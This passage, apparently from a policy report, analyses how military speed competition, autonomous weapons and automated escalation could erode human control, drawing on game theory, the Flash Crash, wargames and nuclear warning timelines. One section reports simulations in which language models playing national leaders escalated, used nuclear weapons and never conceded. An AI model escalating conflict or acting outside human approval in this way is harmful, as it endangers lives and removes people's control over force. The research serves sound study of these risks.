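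In Minab, and in Gaza if the officers are right, the attackers had more freedom to wait. Faster checking could have saved the school, whereas a faster path from nomination to strike would only have destroyed it sooner. A program might compare old and new images of every building on a target list overnight, which would take analysts far longer. The military would then need a rule that removes any building with a discrepancy from the day's targets until someone has resolved it, because the reported alerts, which commanders could bypass, did not protect the children.

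In all of these cases people attacked by mistake, so together they make caution look safer than it is. Histories of nuclear warning also include people who held back, such as Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer who distrusted a false alarm in 1983. But hesitation can be deadly too, as it was for the American frigate *Stark*. In May 1987, fourteen months before the *Vincennes* shot down the airliner, an Iraqi jet hit the *Stark* with two missiles, also in the Gulf. The *Stark* never fired to defend itself, and 37 sailors died.

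## Why rivals may hand decisions to machines that neither side trusts

A navy that remembers the *Stark* may let its ships fire automatically, even if it doubts the software, because it fears responding too late. That fear could spread well beyond missile defence if each rival believes the other has stopped waiting for people to decide. Paul Scharre, who led the Pentagon team that wrote the first US policy on autonomous weapons, has made the best-known version of this argument.

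### A competition in speed

In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), Scharre argues that people and machines together currently make better decisions than machines alone, but machines alone are faster. If one country automates part of its operations to react sooner, its rival becomes less safe and has a reason to automate too. The first country then loses its lead and may automate more. In the end neither is ahead, and both have less control over their own forces. Robert Work, then the US deputy defence secretary, asked in 2016 how his country should respond if competitors' machines proved "able to make decisions faster, even if they're bad".

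Rivals face what political scientists call a security dilemma, in which the steps each state takes to protect itself make the other less secure. Scharre denies that military competition in AI is a traditional arms race, which scholars usually define as abnormally fast growth in military spending. By one estimate he cites, AI research was only about 0.7 percent of the Pentagon's budget in 2020. But he finds "arms race in speed" a useful name for the pressure to automate. He compares the danger to poison gas in the First World War. Germany developed gas partly because it feared French work on it, and soldiers on both sides suffered without either side gaining much.

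In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez in October 2025, Scharre said armed forces might have to speed up "even if they don't want to". He expects the shift to take decades.

### The choice as a game

Suppose two rival states, A and B, each decide whether to keep or remove human approval for attacks. Using invented numbers, say each state scores 3 points if both keep approval. Being faster than the rival adds 3 points, and being slower subtracts 3. Removing approval always subtracts 2, because the weapons make more mistakes and leaders lose some control over the fighting.

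| | B keeps approval | B removes approval |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps approval | A scores 3, B scores 3 | A scores 0, B scores 4 |
| A removes approval | A scores 4, B scores 0 | A scores 1, B scores 1 |

A does better by removing approval whether B keeps it (4 instead of 3) or removes it (1 instead of 0). The same is true for B. Both therefore remove approval and score 1, although each would have scored 3 if both had kept it. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. It can happen even if neither state trusts its machines or wants a war.

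Now suppose being faster adds only 1 point. This might be true of a state that only wants to defend itself and gains little by outpacing a rival that isn't attacking. Being slower still subtracts 3. The 4s in the table become 2s, and A's best choice now depends on B. If B keeps approval, A should keep it too and score 3 instead of 2. If B removes it, A should remove it too and score 1 instead of 0. This is an assurance game, in which each state would keep approval if it were sure that the other would.

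The outcome depends on how the cost of removing approval compares with the gain from being faster and the loss from being slower.

| Cost of removing approval | A state's best choice |
|---|---|
| Less than both the gain and the loss | Remove approval, whatever the rival does |
| More than the gain but less than the loss | Do the same as the rival |
| More than both | Keep approval, whatever the rival does |

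A state's intentions matter as much as its technology. A government planning a surprise attack may gain a great deal from being faster than its rival, while one that only fears such an attack mostly wants to keep up.

### How much suspicion it takes

In the assurance game, A has to estimate the probability *p* that B will remove approval. Keeping approval gives A an average score of 3(1 − *p*), and removing it gives 2(1 − *p*) + *p*. The two are equal when *p* is one-half, so A should keep approval as long as it thinks B will probably do the same. More generally, keeping approval is better when

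*p* < (cost of removal − gain from being faster) ÷ (loss from being slower − gain from being faster)

If being slower loses a state 10 points instead of 3, the threshold falls from one-half to one-ninth. A state that could lose a war in its first hours might then remove approval even if it thought its rival would probably keep it. The political scientist Michael Horowitz, who oversaw the Pentagon office that later rewrote the US policy, has warned that fighting at machine speed can bring defeat sooner as well as victory, according to NTI's *Risky Business*.

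A mistaken belief that a rival is ahead can be enough to make a state hand decisions to machines. An opinion article in The Cipher Brief, an American security publication, argues that human review can be "a structural disadvantage" if adversaries do without it. It states that those adversaries are moving towards machine speed faster than the United States, but offers no evidence about their weapons. ICRAC, a group of researchers who favour limits on autonomous weapons, had earlier asked who would allow a "killer robot gap". The phrase recalls the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when many American politicians believed that the Soviet Union was ahead in long-range missiles, though it was actually behind.

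An accident can also destroy trust. Lamberth and Scharre (2023), in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, describe how Britain and Germany refrained from bombing each other's cities in the Second World War until August 1940, when German aircraft bombed central London by mistake. Britain retaliated against Berlin, and Hitler ordered the Blitz. If an autonomous weapon malfunctioned, the other side might similarly mistake the malfunction for a decision to abandon human approval.

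In a prisoner's dilemma, a state would gain by removing approval even if it were certain that its rival would keep it, so trust doesn't solve the problem, but the threat of retaliation might. Suppose the scores in the first table recur every year. Compared with mutual restraint, a state that secretly removes approval gains 1 point for each year its rival fails to notice, then loses 2 points a year once the rival follows. Over ten years, the state comes out ahead only if its cheating stays hidden for at least seven.

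Lamberth and Scharre cite James Morrow, who studied 48 wars between states and found that reciprocity was key to whether armies obeyed the laws of war. But the threat of later retaliation is weak if the war may be over in a week, and it works only if the rival can detect cheating.

### Why neither side can check

Inspectors can count missiles, but a drone that waits for an operator's approval may differ from one that doesn't only by a software setting. Horowitz's article *When Speed Kills* (2019) considers how this could affect arms races. According to GovAI's *Michael C. Horowitz on When Speed Kills*, a summary of a talk on the same research, he focuses on autonomous weapons' potential for greater speed and less human control. Because states can't see each other's programming, each may prepare for the worst its rival could have built. He has called arms control in this area "extremely hard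 to verify using traditional arms-control techniques", as Penn Today's *Autonomous weapons and the new laws of war* reports.

Letting inspectors read the software would provide only limited assurance. Lamberth and Scharre point out that a state could install different software as soon as the inspectors left, which is much quicker than building a missile. Inspections could also expose weaknesses that an enemy might exploit. To reduce that risk, CSET's *AI Verification* proposes that inspectors examine only the parts of a system that control the use of force and confirm that AI cannot operate them.

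Lamberth and Scharre consider several ways round the problem, each with a serious drawback:

- Monitoring devices could alert inspectors whenever software changes. But a routine update on the eve of a war might then look like cheating. Building the permitted code into hardware would avoid this, at the price of making it harder to improve.
- States could ban something visible, such as all small armed drones, whether autonomous or not. This would be easier to check, but armies would have to give up the piloted drones on which both sides in Ukraine rely.
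- Rules could govern behaviour, for instance how close an autonomous ship may come to other vessels. Rivals could watch for violations, but an update could change the behaviour overnight.
- Governments could restrict advanced chips. This might limit who can train the largest AI models, but it would do little about a weapon like the Molniya that hit Zaporizhzhia, whose computer costs a few hundred dollars.

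Physical evidence can sometimes show that no one approved a drone's choice of target, but it can rarely confirm that someone did. The Molniya drones had no antennas for a control link, so an operator almost certainly could not have approved their final choice of target. An antenna on another drone would show only that someone could have been in contact with it.

Proving that a weapon is autonomous is also difficult. The Lowy Institute's *Speed over judgement is winning the AI arms race* recounts Horowitz's thought experiment about autonomous American ships enforcing the blockade during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. Soviet captains might have turned back if they believed the ships would automatically fire on any vessel that crossed the line. But Moscow might have suspected that the claim about the ships' programming was a bluff.

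Because a software change can remove the need for human approval within minutes, a state doesn't have to make that change in peacetime as a precaution. It can wait for signs that its rival has done so, such as responses too fast for any human, and lose only the time it takes to notice and follow. This is reassuring, but it also means that a state's conduct in peacetime reveals little about what it would do in a war.

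### What armed forces said and did in 2025 and 2026

American leaders talk as if they were in a race. On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed an AI strategy for the Pentagon, which the administration calls the Department of War. The strategy states that "speed wins" and tells officials to treat moving too slowly as a greater danger than "imperfect alignment", meaning AI systems that don't do quite what their users intend (Department of War, 2026). Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said that "speed defines victory in the AI era", according to GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*.

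Most of the strategy concerns how fast the Pentagon adopts AI, not how fast weapons fire. It sets a goal of giving soldiers the newest commercial models within 30 days of public release. It lists testing and certification among the "blockers" to remove, and sets up a board that can waive any requirement not fixed by law. One of its projects would develop AI agents for work "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". That project could eventually affect who decides on a strike, but the document does not order the military to remove human approval.

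The planned Autonomous Warfare Command also has more to do with buying and organising drones than with delegating decisions. When Hegseth announced it on 30 September, he said Ukraine had shown the need for a system that "maximizes the ability to adapt" (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). A Pentagon memo of 30 November gives the command the mission of rapidly building affordable unmanned forces and "winning the cost exchange", which means destroying expensive weapons with cheap ones (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). The same article reports that the Pentagon plans to send the president its choice of commander by 7 January 2027 and wants the command operating by 1 October. The US Army is setting up a separate command for autonomous systems (Scanlon, 2026, *US Army to stand up command for unmanned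 and autonomous warfare*).

These plans fit Scharre's prediction about approval less well than his warning of a "race to the bottom" on safety, in which armed forces rush new systems into service before testing them properly. A state can do this while still requiring a person to approve every attack.

Senior American officers say they want to keep people in the loop. Scharre told Rodriguez that this is a strong belief within the US military, although it isn't official policy. Admiral Cooper, for example, promised during the Iran war that humans would always decide what to shoot. In the same war, General Conley's staff saved time by removing people from steps in the transfer of intelligence, but not from the approval of strikes. These sincere statements are evidence of what commanders prefer, but in the prisoner's dilemma each side removes human approval even though both would prefer to keep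 it.

Russia has gone further in practice, since its Molniyas apparently chose their exact targets without an operator. Ukraine officially forbids autonomous targeting in the final stage of an attack but has tested it in Crimea. This looks a little like the assurance game, with one side moving towards what the other has done. But jamming gave both armies a reason to automate that had little to do with reaction time. Scharre also said in October 2025 that most drones in Ukraine were still remotely controlled. The war is therefore good evidence that combat pressure can erode human control, but weaker evidence that competition over speed does.

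Less is public about China. Some Chinese scholars, including one at an army college in Nanjing, have predicted a "battlefield singularity", the point at which combat becomes too fast for human decisions, but this is not a policy. In a 2022 paper for the Geneva talks, China said that unacceptable autonomous weapons are, among other things, impossible to stop once they have started. That description would allow weapons that choose their own targets under a supervisor who can switch them off. An American commission predicted in 2021 that Russia and China would probably test their systems less rigorously than the United States. An American planner who believed this would have had more reason to expect the worst, whether or not the prediction was right.

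### Would armed forces accept the risk?

Horowitz's main objection is that unreliable weapons endanger the side that uses them. Patriot batteries, for example, shot down friendly aircraft in 2003. He told Jordan Schneider, in *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*, that "nobody wants their weapons to work more than militaries", because soldiers' lives depend on them. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, adds that armed forces prefer full control over their weapons, especially the most destructive ones. Applied to the game, his argument is that removing human approval often harms a state more than the extra speed helps it, so a sensible state would keep approval whatever its rival did.

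Scharre agrees that armed forces want control and reliable weapons, but he replies that they routinely accept one danger to avoid another. Accidents caused nearly a third of deaths among US service members between 2006 and 2020. While developing the V-22 Osprey, an aircraft that takes off like a helicopter, the Pentagon ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow problem because of pressure to stay on schedule. The problem later caused a crash that killed 19 people. The Pentagon continued the programme because it wanted the aircraft. In wartime, a commander who expects to lose without a faster weapon may use it despite a high risk of accidents.

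The V-22 shows that armed forces will rush a machine into service, but its pilots remained in control, so missile defence is a closer comparison. Horowitz says about 40 militaries have used autonomous weapons since the early 1980s, and Scharre notes that crews have rarely used the automatic modes of their air defences in combat. Navies and armies accepted machine decisions where waiting could mean losing a ship or a base, and for decades mostly limited them to those cases. This history supports Horowitz's view that armed forces can set limits for their own reasons. It is less reassuring about the future, because until recently they had few machines that could have taken over many other decisions.

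Both men favour steps that would help rivals trust each other's restraint. Horowitz suggests an agreement on incidents involving autonomous systems, modelled on the 1972 US-Soviet agreement on dangerous encounters at sea. It would let rivals explain an accident before anyone treated it as a change of policy. Scharre recommends "costly signals", such as spending heavily on testing, because a state that planned to field unsafe weapons would have little reason to pay for them. He also advises leaders not to talk about an AI arms race. Hegseth's strategy uses that phrase when explaining why the Pentagon must be able to replace parts of its AI systems quickly.

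## How opposing automated systems could escalate a conflict

If two rivals both let machines decide when to fire, their weapons could start fighting before either government has decided to fight. Nobody has observed such a "flash war". The argument that one could happen is based on reasoning about how automatic rules interact, a stock-market crash in 2010, and games and simulations that are only partly relevant.

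### How two sets of rules interact

Suppose two countries keep armed, uncrewed patrol boats in a disputed strait. Country A programs its boats to jam the radar of any armed vessel that comes within two kilometres. Country B programs its boats to treat jamming as preparation for an attack and to call in the nearest boats for support. A current carries one of B's boats too close to one of A's, which jams it. Three more of B's boats arrive, and A's boats jam those too, which brings still more. B's software also lets a boat fire if several vessels are jamming it at once, and eventually one of B's boats fires.

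Each rule looks reasonable by itself, and nobody ordered a battle, but neither navy could test its boats against the other's secret rules.

Two booksellers' pricing programs drove each other's prices up in a similar way on Amazon in 2011. The biologist Michael Eisen noticed that the sellers were asking millions of dollars for *The Making of a Fly*, a genetics textbook. One program set its price at 0.9983 times the other's, to undercut it slightly. The other charged about 1.27 times the first one's price, perhaps because its seller had no copy and planned to buy one if an order came in. Together, these rules raised both prices by about 27 percent a day, until the more expensive copy cost $23.7 million. The programs changed their prices only once a day, so either seller could easily have stopped the increases, but apparently neither was checking the prices.

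### A simple model of escalation

Let each response be *k* times as strong as the one before it, and let each cycle, from one response to the next, take *t* seconds. If people need *T* seconds to notice the exchange and stop it, then

latest response = first response × *k*^(*T*/*t*)

counting only completed cycles. The table uses invented values, with *k* at 1.2 and people stepping in after one minute.

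| Length of a cycle | Cycles completed in one minute | Latest response compared with the first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 60 | About 56,000 times as strong |
| 5 seconds | 12 | About 9 times |
| 20 seconds | 3 | 1.7 times |
| 10 minutes | None | The same |

If opposing automated systems respond to each other every second, people find out only after the exchange has grown far out of proportion to whatever started it, whereas a ten-minute cycle gives them minutes to intervene before the second response.

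The result depends just as heavily on *k*. If *k* is 1.1, sixty cycles multiply the first response about 300 times instead of 56,000. If *k* is 0.9, sixty cycles reduce it to less than a five-hundredth of its original strength, and faster machines would end the incident sooner. Speed is therefore dangerous only when each side tends to respond with more force than it received.

Neither side can find out by itself whether the two systems would escalate a conflict. Suppose A's software answers every action with 0.9 times the force and B's answers with 1.5 times. Each pair of responses then multiplies the force by 1.35, so the exchange grows. But if A's engineers tested their software against a copy of itself, each pair would multiply the force by 0.81, and every incident would die down.

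### The Flash Crash of 2010

On 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed and recovered within about half an hour. Scharre's *Army of None* and many later works use this "Flash Crash" as the main analogy for a flash war.

Two US regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, traced the 2010 flash crash to a large sale in a volatile market. An investment company wanted to sell 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, whose value followed the S&P 500 share index. It used a program that sold at a rate equal to 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-frequency trading programs bought many of the contracts and then passed them back and forth. In 14 seconds they traded more than 27,000 contracts but, taken together, bought only about 200 more than they sold. This trading raised the volume, so the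 company's program sold faster.

At its lowest point, the Dow Jones index was down almost 1,000 points, or about 9 percent. At 2:45:28 p.m., an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused trading in the futures contract for five seconds. When trading resumed, buyers had returned, and the contract's price steadied and started to recover. Many shares kept falling for several minutes. Some traded for a cent and others for $100,000, but most were back near their earlier prices by 3 p.m.

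The exchange disputed how much the big sale had mattered. In 2015 American prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, a trader working from his parents' house in London, with contributing to the crash by placing large orders that he meant to cancel. His fake orders make the comparison with war more worrying, because an enemy has much stronger reasons to deceive other people's programs than a trader seeking profit, and could use decoys or false radio signals to provoke a reaction.

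### Where the analogy fails

The five-second pause worked because every order for the contract passed through one exchange's computers, which could stop all the traders at once. Countries at war have no shared system that can stop both sides' weapons. A government can halt its own weapons, but it may lose them if the other side's keep firing. Governments also cannot undo the sinking of a ship the way regulators later cancelled more than 20,000 of the most abnormally priced trades.

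In another respect, escalation can be worse in markets than in wars, because a program can buy and sell the same contract thousands of times, while a missile can be used only once. Suppose the first response in the model is a single missile and the two sides have 1,000 missiles between them. With *k* at 1.2, they would run out during the thirtieth response, long before the exchange had grown 56,000-fold. If the cycles really took one second, both sides would still fire everything in half a minute, but missiles take far longer than that to launch and arrive.

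### Wargames with human players

The American research organisation RAND tested this idea in a wargame set in a future Asia dominated by China. The United States, Japan and South Korea tried to balance Chinese power, and all sides had autonomous weapons. Yuna Wong, who led the work, said the question was whether things could "escalate at machine speeds" if decisions were made at those speeds. In RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020), she recalls that the designers had wondered whether robots might destroy only each other and nobody would much care. Instead people died, and "it was a different game after that". She says the machines escalated the conflict in ways the players had not expected and could not manage.

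RAND's *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020) concludes that the speed of autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation in a wargame. Players also switched their weapons to different levels of autonomy to signal resolve. If real commanders did this, they would shorten the time for decisions just as a crisis was getting worse. According to the report, machines are likely to be bad at understanding human signals, especially signals that an opponent wants to de-escalate.

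RAND calls the work exploratory. The autonomous weapons existed only in the scenario, so the result depended partly on the designers' assumptions about them. There was also no matching game with slower weapons, so it is hard to say how much of the escalation came from speed. The game is better evidence of how hard experienced people find the problem to manage than of how real systems would behave.

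The political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg used games, surveys and discussions to compare how military personnel respond to losing a drone and losing a crewed aircraft in similar circumstances. According to the Australian military journal The Forge, he found that the loss of a drone provoked less aggressive retaliation than the loss of a crewed aircraft. In the model, taking people off the front line may therefore lower *k*. RAND's players showed a similar pattern when the first humans died.

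The article in The Forge argues that drones can nevertheless cause escalation, because leaders take risks with them that they would not take with a pilot's life. It cites the American Global Hawk surveillance drone that Iran shot down in 2019. President Trump ordered a strike in return but called it off less than an hour before it was due, and the United States responded with cyberattacks instead. The shootdown was reckless, but the American response fits Lin-Greenberg's finding fairly well.

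The journal's other main example began in February 2018, when Israel shot down an armed Iranian drone that had entered its airspace from Syria, then bombed the airbase it had come from. Syrian missiles brought down one of the Israeli F-16s, and Israel responded by striking Syrian air defences and other military positions near Damascus. The drone started the fighting, but the broader strikes came after the loss of a crewed aircraft. Russia eventually stepped in to calm the conflict, a little as the Chicago exchange had done in the market, though far more slowly.

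These cases involved remotely piloted drones and commanders who had time to choose their next move. They show how an opponent may respond to a loss, but not what happens when software chooses the response within seconds.

### Simulations with language models

Other researchers have replaced the human players with large language models. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) tested five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. In each simulation, one model ran all eight fictional nations for 14 turns, each representing a day. On each turn, the model chose from 27 actions ranging from peace talks to nuclear attack. The researchers scored each action from −2 for de-escalation to 60 for nuclear use.

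All five models escalated at first, even when the scenario began without a conflict, and none showed statistically significant de-escalation over the two weeks. In some runs with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the escalation score jumped by more than half in a single turn. GPT-4 and Claude 2 never used nuclear weapons, but GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 occasionally did. GPT-4-Base, a version without the usual safety training, used them in about 7 percent of its actions, once with the explanation "We have it! Let's use it." These models are now several generations old, so the results are mainly of historical interest.

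Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, ran a more elaborate test with GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, which newer models have since replaced. The models played the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 games. On every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action. Both sides chose at the same time, and their actions could differ from what they had announced. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 percent of the games, and no model ever chose any of the eight options to concede or surrender.

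The rules also included accidents, in which the program occasionally replaced a model's choice with a more escalatory one and disclosed this only to that model. At least one accident occurred in 86 percent of the games. GPT-5.2 reached all-out nuclear war twice, both times because an accident raised a less extreme choice to the maximum. Gemini deliberately chose all-out war once. These accidents resemble malfunctions in an autonomous weapon, because the opponent sees an attack and cannot know that nobody intended it.

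GPT-5.2 escalated much further in games with deadlines. The highest level it reached in a game rose from a median of 175, roughly nuclear posturing, to 900 on a scale that ends at 1,000. Against the other two models, it lost all four games without a deadline and won six of the eight with one. Payne acknowledges that the games with deadlines also had different scenarios, so the deadline may not explain the whole change.

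This result is little evidence about machine speed, because the deadlines counted turns, not seconds, and the models had as long to work on each move as before. A deadline meant the losing side would soon have no more chances, which is a different pressure from having to answer within a second. In Rivera and colleagues' simulation, each turn was a day long. In terms of the model, both simulations provide some evidence about *k*, how strongly each side responds, but almost none about *t*.

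Even the evidence these experiments provide about *k* depends on the set-up. Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, repeated part of Rivera and colleagues' experiment with a small model from the French company Mistral. Reducing the randomness of the model's output cut the average escalation score by 48 percent. Instructing the model to consider ways to de-escalate before acting cut the score by 57 percent and eliminated nuclear attacks in the experiment.

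They conclude that the earlier alarm was overdone. But all eight nations in their game received the same calming instruction, whereas a real state can adjust only its own software. They also did not measure whether the calmer nations achieved their goals. Payne's results suggest that restraint can put a nation at a disadvantage. GPT-5.2 was most restrained in the games without a deadline, and its opponents exploited this.

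Dustin League and William Dawson, analysts at an American nuclear weapons laboratory, got different results again in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (2026). In their game, two nuclear-armed states run by language models avoided war over a disputed border, and did so again after one received new tactical nuclear weapons. They used nuclear weapons only after the researchers told that state to settle the dispute on its own terms. League and Dawson suspect that the objective matters more than the model. Writing in War on the Rocks, Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie instead blame the models' training texts, which contain much more about coercion than about calming a crisis. League and Dawson can't rule out that explanation, because they ran each version only a few times and let the models write their own moves instead of choosing from a menu.

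Fewer studies have put people through the same tests. *Human vs. Machine* (2024) compared 107 national security experts with players simulated by language models in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. According to Payne's summary, the models were significantly more aggressive. That is a reason not to let a language model run a crisis, but hardly anyone proposes doing so. The software in a patrol boat or an interceptor is usually much simpler and follows rules that its owners wrote, so its tendency to escalate depends on those rules.

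### Altmann and Sauer on striking first

In their influential paper *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* (2017), the physicist Jürgen Altmann and the political scientist Frank Sauer warn that autonomous weapons could cause crisis instability, in which each side has a reason to strike first because it fears being struck first.

If two swarms of armed drones were operating close together during a severe crisis, a swarm that waited for confirmation of an attack might lose much of its strength before it could respond. Each side would therefore want its software to fire at the first sign of an attack, within seconds and without human approval. But a glint of sunlight can look like a rocket flame, and a sudden turn or a malfunction can look like the start of an assault.

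A hypothetical example shows how strong the temptation to strike first could be. Sides A and B each have 100 drones, and every drone that attacks destroys an average of 0.6 enemy drones. If A strikes first, it destroys 60 of B's drones, and B's remaining 40 destroy 24 of A's. A is left with 76 drones and B with 40. If B strikes first, the numbers are reversed. If neither strikes, both keep all 100, so two sides that trusted each other's software not to attack would have no reason to strike.

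False alarms could break that trust even if they were rare. If each pair of opposing swarms produced one false alarm in 1,000 hours, and 50 such pairs faced each other around the clock, a false alarm would occur about every 20 hours. A human supervisor could dismiss most of them, given a few minutes, but software programmed to fire at the first sign of an attack would fire before the supervisor had finished checking.

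Altmann and Sauer make a logical case that this kind of escalation is possible, but they don't estimate how likely it is. It would also require governments to place large numbers of such weapons close together and authorise them to attack the other side's forces, not just to shoot down incoming missiles.

### What slows escalation down

An exchange between automated systems can escalate only if software on both sides is allowed to strike back, for example at the ship that launched a missile. Most automatic weapons in service today lack that authority. A Phalanx gun fires at the incoming missile, and destroying the missile gives the enemy's machines nothing new to respond to.

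Distance also lengthens the cycle of attack and response. A missile flying at 300 metres per second takes about five and a half minutes to cover 100 kilometres. If both sides waited for missiles to land before responding, thirty responses would take nearly three hours. They could instead respond as soon as they detected a launch, which might take only seconds, but a state whose forces can survive the first attack has little to gain from responding that quickly. Ammunition is another limit, because a warship that has emptied its launch tubes usually has to return to port to reload.

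Political control may be the most important limit on escalation. Software can use only the weapons people have connected to it, and only in the ways they have allowed. Two groups of autonomous patrol boats could sink each other in a minute, but they could not order an invasion or bomb a capital. Leaders would have to decide to do that, and they might hold back, as Trump did when he called off strikes on Iran after it shot down a Global Hawk drone.

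Because of these limits, machines alone are unlikely to turn a minor incident into a major war. They could more plausibly start a fight that people then continue. Leaders might learn that several ships had sunk and sailors had died before anyone could tell them why. They would have time to think, but they would be under much greater pressure to retaliate. If the other side said its software had malfunctioned, that might sound like an excuse.

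People who rely on software can also escalate a conflict quickly, even if the software controls no weapons. *The Machine Beneath*, by three American officers (Price, Walker and Wiley, 2018), tells a fictional story in which the United States and China go from crisis to a limited nuclear exchange in a two-hour "flash war", although neither uses fully autonomous weapons. James Johnson, who studies AI and nuclear strategy, similarly argues that software that supports leaders' decisions would be "fundamentally destabilizing" if it replaced human empathy and critical thinking. The story is not evidence, and Johnson's argument is theoretical, but together they suggest that political control limits escalation less if both governments rely on fast, untested software to understand events.

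### Where the limits are weakest

In cyber operations, malicious code can cross the world in less than a second and be copied for free. In 2017 Russian military hackers released NotPetya, a program that spread by itself from Ukraine through companies' networks. It soon crippled businesses in many other countries, including the Danish shipping company Maersk, and caused an estimated $10 billion of damage. Edward Snowden, the former American intelligence contractor, told Wired in 2014 that the National Security Agency was developing a system called MonsterMind, which would block cyberattacks automatically and could also strike back. He warned that it might hit an innocent country's computers, because attackers often disguise their location.

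There are some limits on how far cyberattacks can escalate a conflict. Breaking into a well-defended network often takes months of preparation, and defenders can usually repair a flaw once attackers have used it. A state may therefore run out of useful attacks, much as it runs out of missiles. A state can also use a cyberattack in place of a more violent response, as the United States did in 2019. The danger is greater if code spreads to systems the attacker didn't intend to reach, particularly those that control nuclear weapons.

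Missile flight times do little to slow escalation between forces at close range. If two groups of uncrewed boats are two kilometres apart, a missile travelling at 300 metres per second crosses the gap in under seven seconds. Even if each side waited for the other's missile to land before firing back, there could be 17 responses in two minutes. If each response were 1.2 times as strong as the one before (*k* = 1.2), the last would be about 18 times as strong as the first. Ammunition would then become the main limit on escalation.

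The rules that help crews avoid such clashes don't cover uncrewed craft well. Tom Shugart, a retired submarine commander at CNAS, organised a wargame on this problem. According to Breaking Defense, he found that existing agreements either apply only to crewed ships and aircraft or require precautions that an uncrewed vessel can't take, such as keeping a lookout. Governments can reduce this danger fairly cheaply by keeping armed, uncrewed forces further apart, since doubling the distance between them doubles the flight time.

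**Directed-energy weapons**, such as lasers, hit almost instantly and can keep firing as long as they have power, but current lasers have limits that make them less suited to a flash war. The beam usually has to stay on one spot for several seconds to burn through it, reaches only a few kilometres in many conditions, and weakens in fog or rain. Navies and armies want lasers mainly to shoot down drones and missiles, which gives an enemy's software little to respond to. A laser that blinded a satellite would be more dangerous, because the satellite's owner might lose its warning of a missile attack and take the loss as a sign that one was about to begin.

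## Nuclear warning and the minutes left to leaders

A nuclear missile can travel between continents in about half an hour. A president who wants to respond before it lands has only a small part of that time to decide. Leaders have faced this problem since the Cold War, but fast conventional weapons and software could make it worse, even if no machine controls a nuclear weapon.

### From launch to impact

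Global Zero (2020), a group that campaigns against nuclear weapons, traces a hypothetical Russian attack on the United States minute by minute. About a minute after launch, an infrared satellite detects the missile's hot exhaust and sends the data to several command centres at once. Crews there must judge whether the launch is real. Ground radars provide a separate check, but they cannot detect a missile until it rises above their horizon, which takes several more minutes. Senior officers then call the president to describe the attack and explain the options. If the president orders a launch, the launch crews must receive the order and confirm that it is genuine before they fire.

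American land-based missiles must also get clear of their silos before enemy warheads arrive. A 1975 RAND report, described by the National Security Archive (2019), estimated that the missiles would reach high altitude about seven minutes after the president's decision. In the table, which uses that figure, the times for confirmation and briefing are assumptions, and the submarine is about 3,000 kilometres from its targets.

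| Minutes | Missile launched from Russia | Missile launched from a submarine |
|---|---|---|
| Flight time | 30 | 15 |
| A satellite detects the launch | 1 | 1 |
| Crews assess it and radar confirms it | 10 | 4 |
| Officers reach and brief the president | 4 | 4 |
| The order goes out and American missiles get clear | 7 | 7 |
| Left for the decision | 8 | None |

Published estimates of how long a US president would have to decide how to respond to a Russian nuclear attack depend on assumptions. According to the Congressional Research Service, analysts think the president would have less than 10 minutes to absorb the information, review the options and decide. NTI, a Washington organisation that works to reduce nuclear risks, estimates two or three minutes at best.

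A missile from a nearby submarine could arrive before the president was able to respond. The United States could still retaliate afterward with its own submarines, which it keeps hidden at sea. They need about 12 minutes to launch after an order, compared with two for land-based missiles, according to NTI, but they can launch hours or days after an attack.

### Launch on warning

Much of the time pressure comes from launch on warning, the practice of firing missiles after sensors report an attack but before the first warheads land. An enemy knows where the silos are, so a president who waits could lose most of the roughly 400 missiles in them. A 1968 history of the Strategic Air Command, which then ran America's bombers and land-based missiles, suggested that firing on warning was "the best military answer" to the threat from Soviet submarines.

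The United States calls its version of this option "launch under attack". An article in The Daily Signal, a conservative news site, argues that the president has other responses available, so the country does not rely on launch on warning. Both descriptions can be accurate, because the president may choose to wait even though the armed forces also prepare for a prompt launch. Once the missiles are launched, nobody can call them back if the warning turns out to be false.

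In 2018 Congress asked for a study of ways to give presidents more time to decide, which led to *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment* by Chambers, Warden and colleagues. Without any new technology, a president who planned to retaliate only from submarines would have hours to decide instead of minutes. In *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, Kimball (2026) favours moving away from plans for prompt retaliation. Defenders of the prompt option reply that giving it up might tempt an enemy to attack the missile silos.

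### Petrov and the American false alarms

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty in a bunker south of Moscow that received data from the Soviet Union's new early-warning satellites. The system indicated that a missile had been launched from an American base, followed by four more. Petrov told his superiors that it was a false alarm.

He doubted the warning because he thought an American first strike would involve hundreds of missiles, not five. He also knew that the system was new and had faults, and the operators who watched the satellite's pictures could not see any missiles. Soviet radars later found nothing either, but he had to make his report before they could have detected a missile. He said afterwards that he had been only about 50 percent sure. The satellite had apparently mistaken sunlight reflected from high clouds for rocket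 exhaust.

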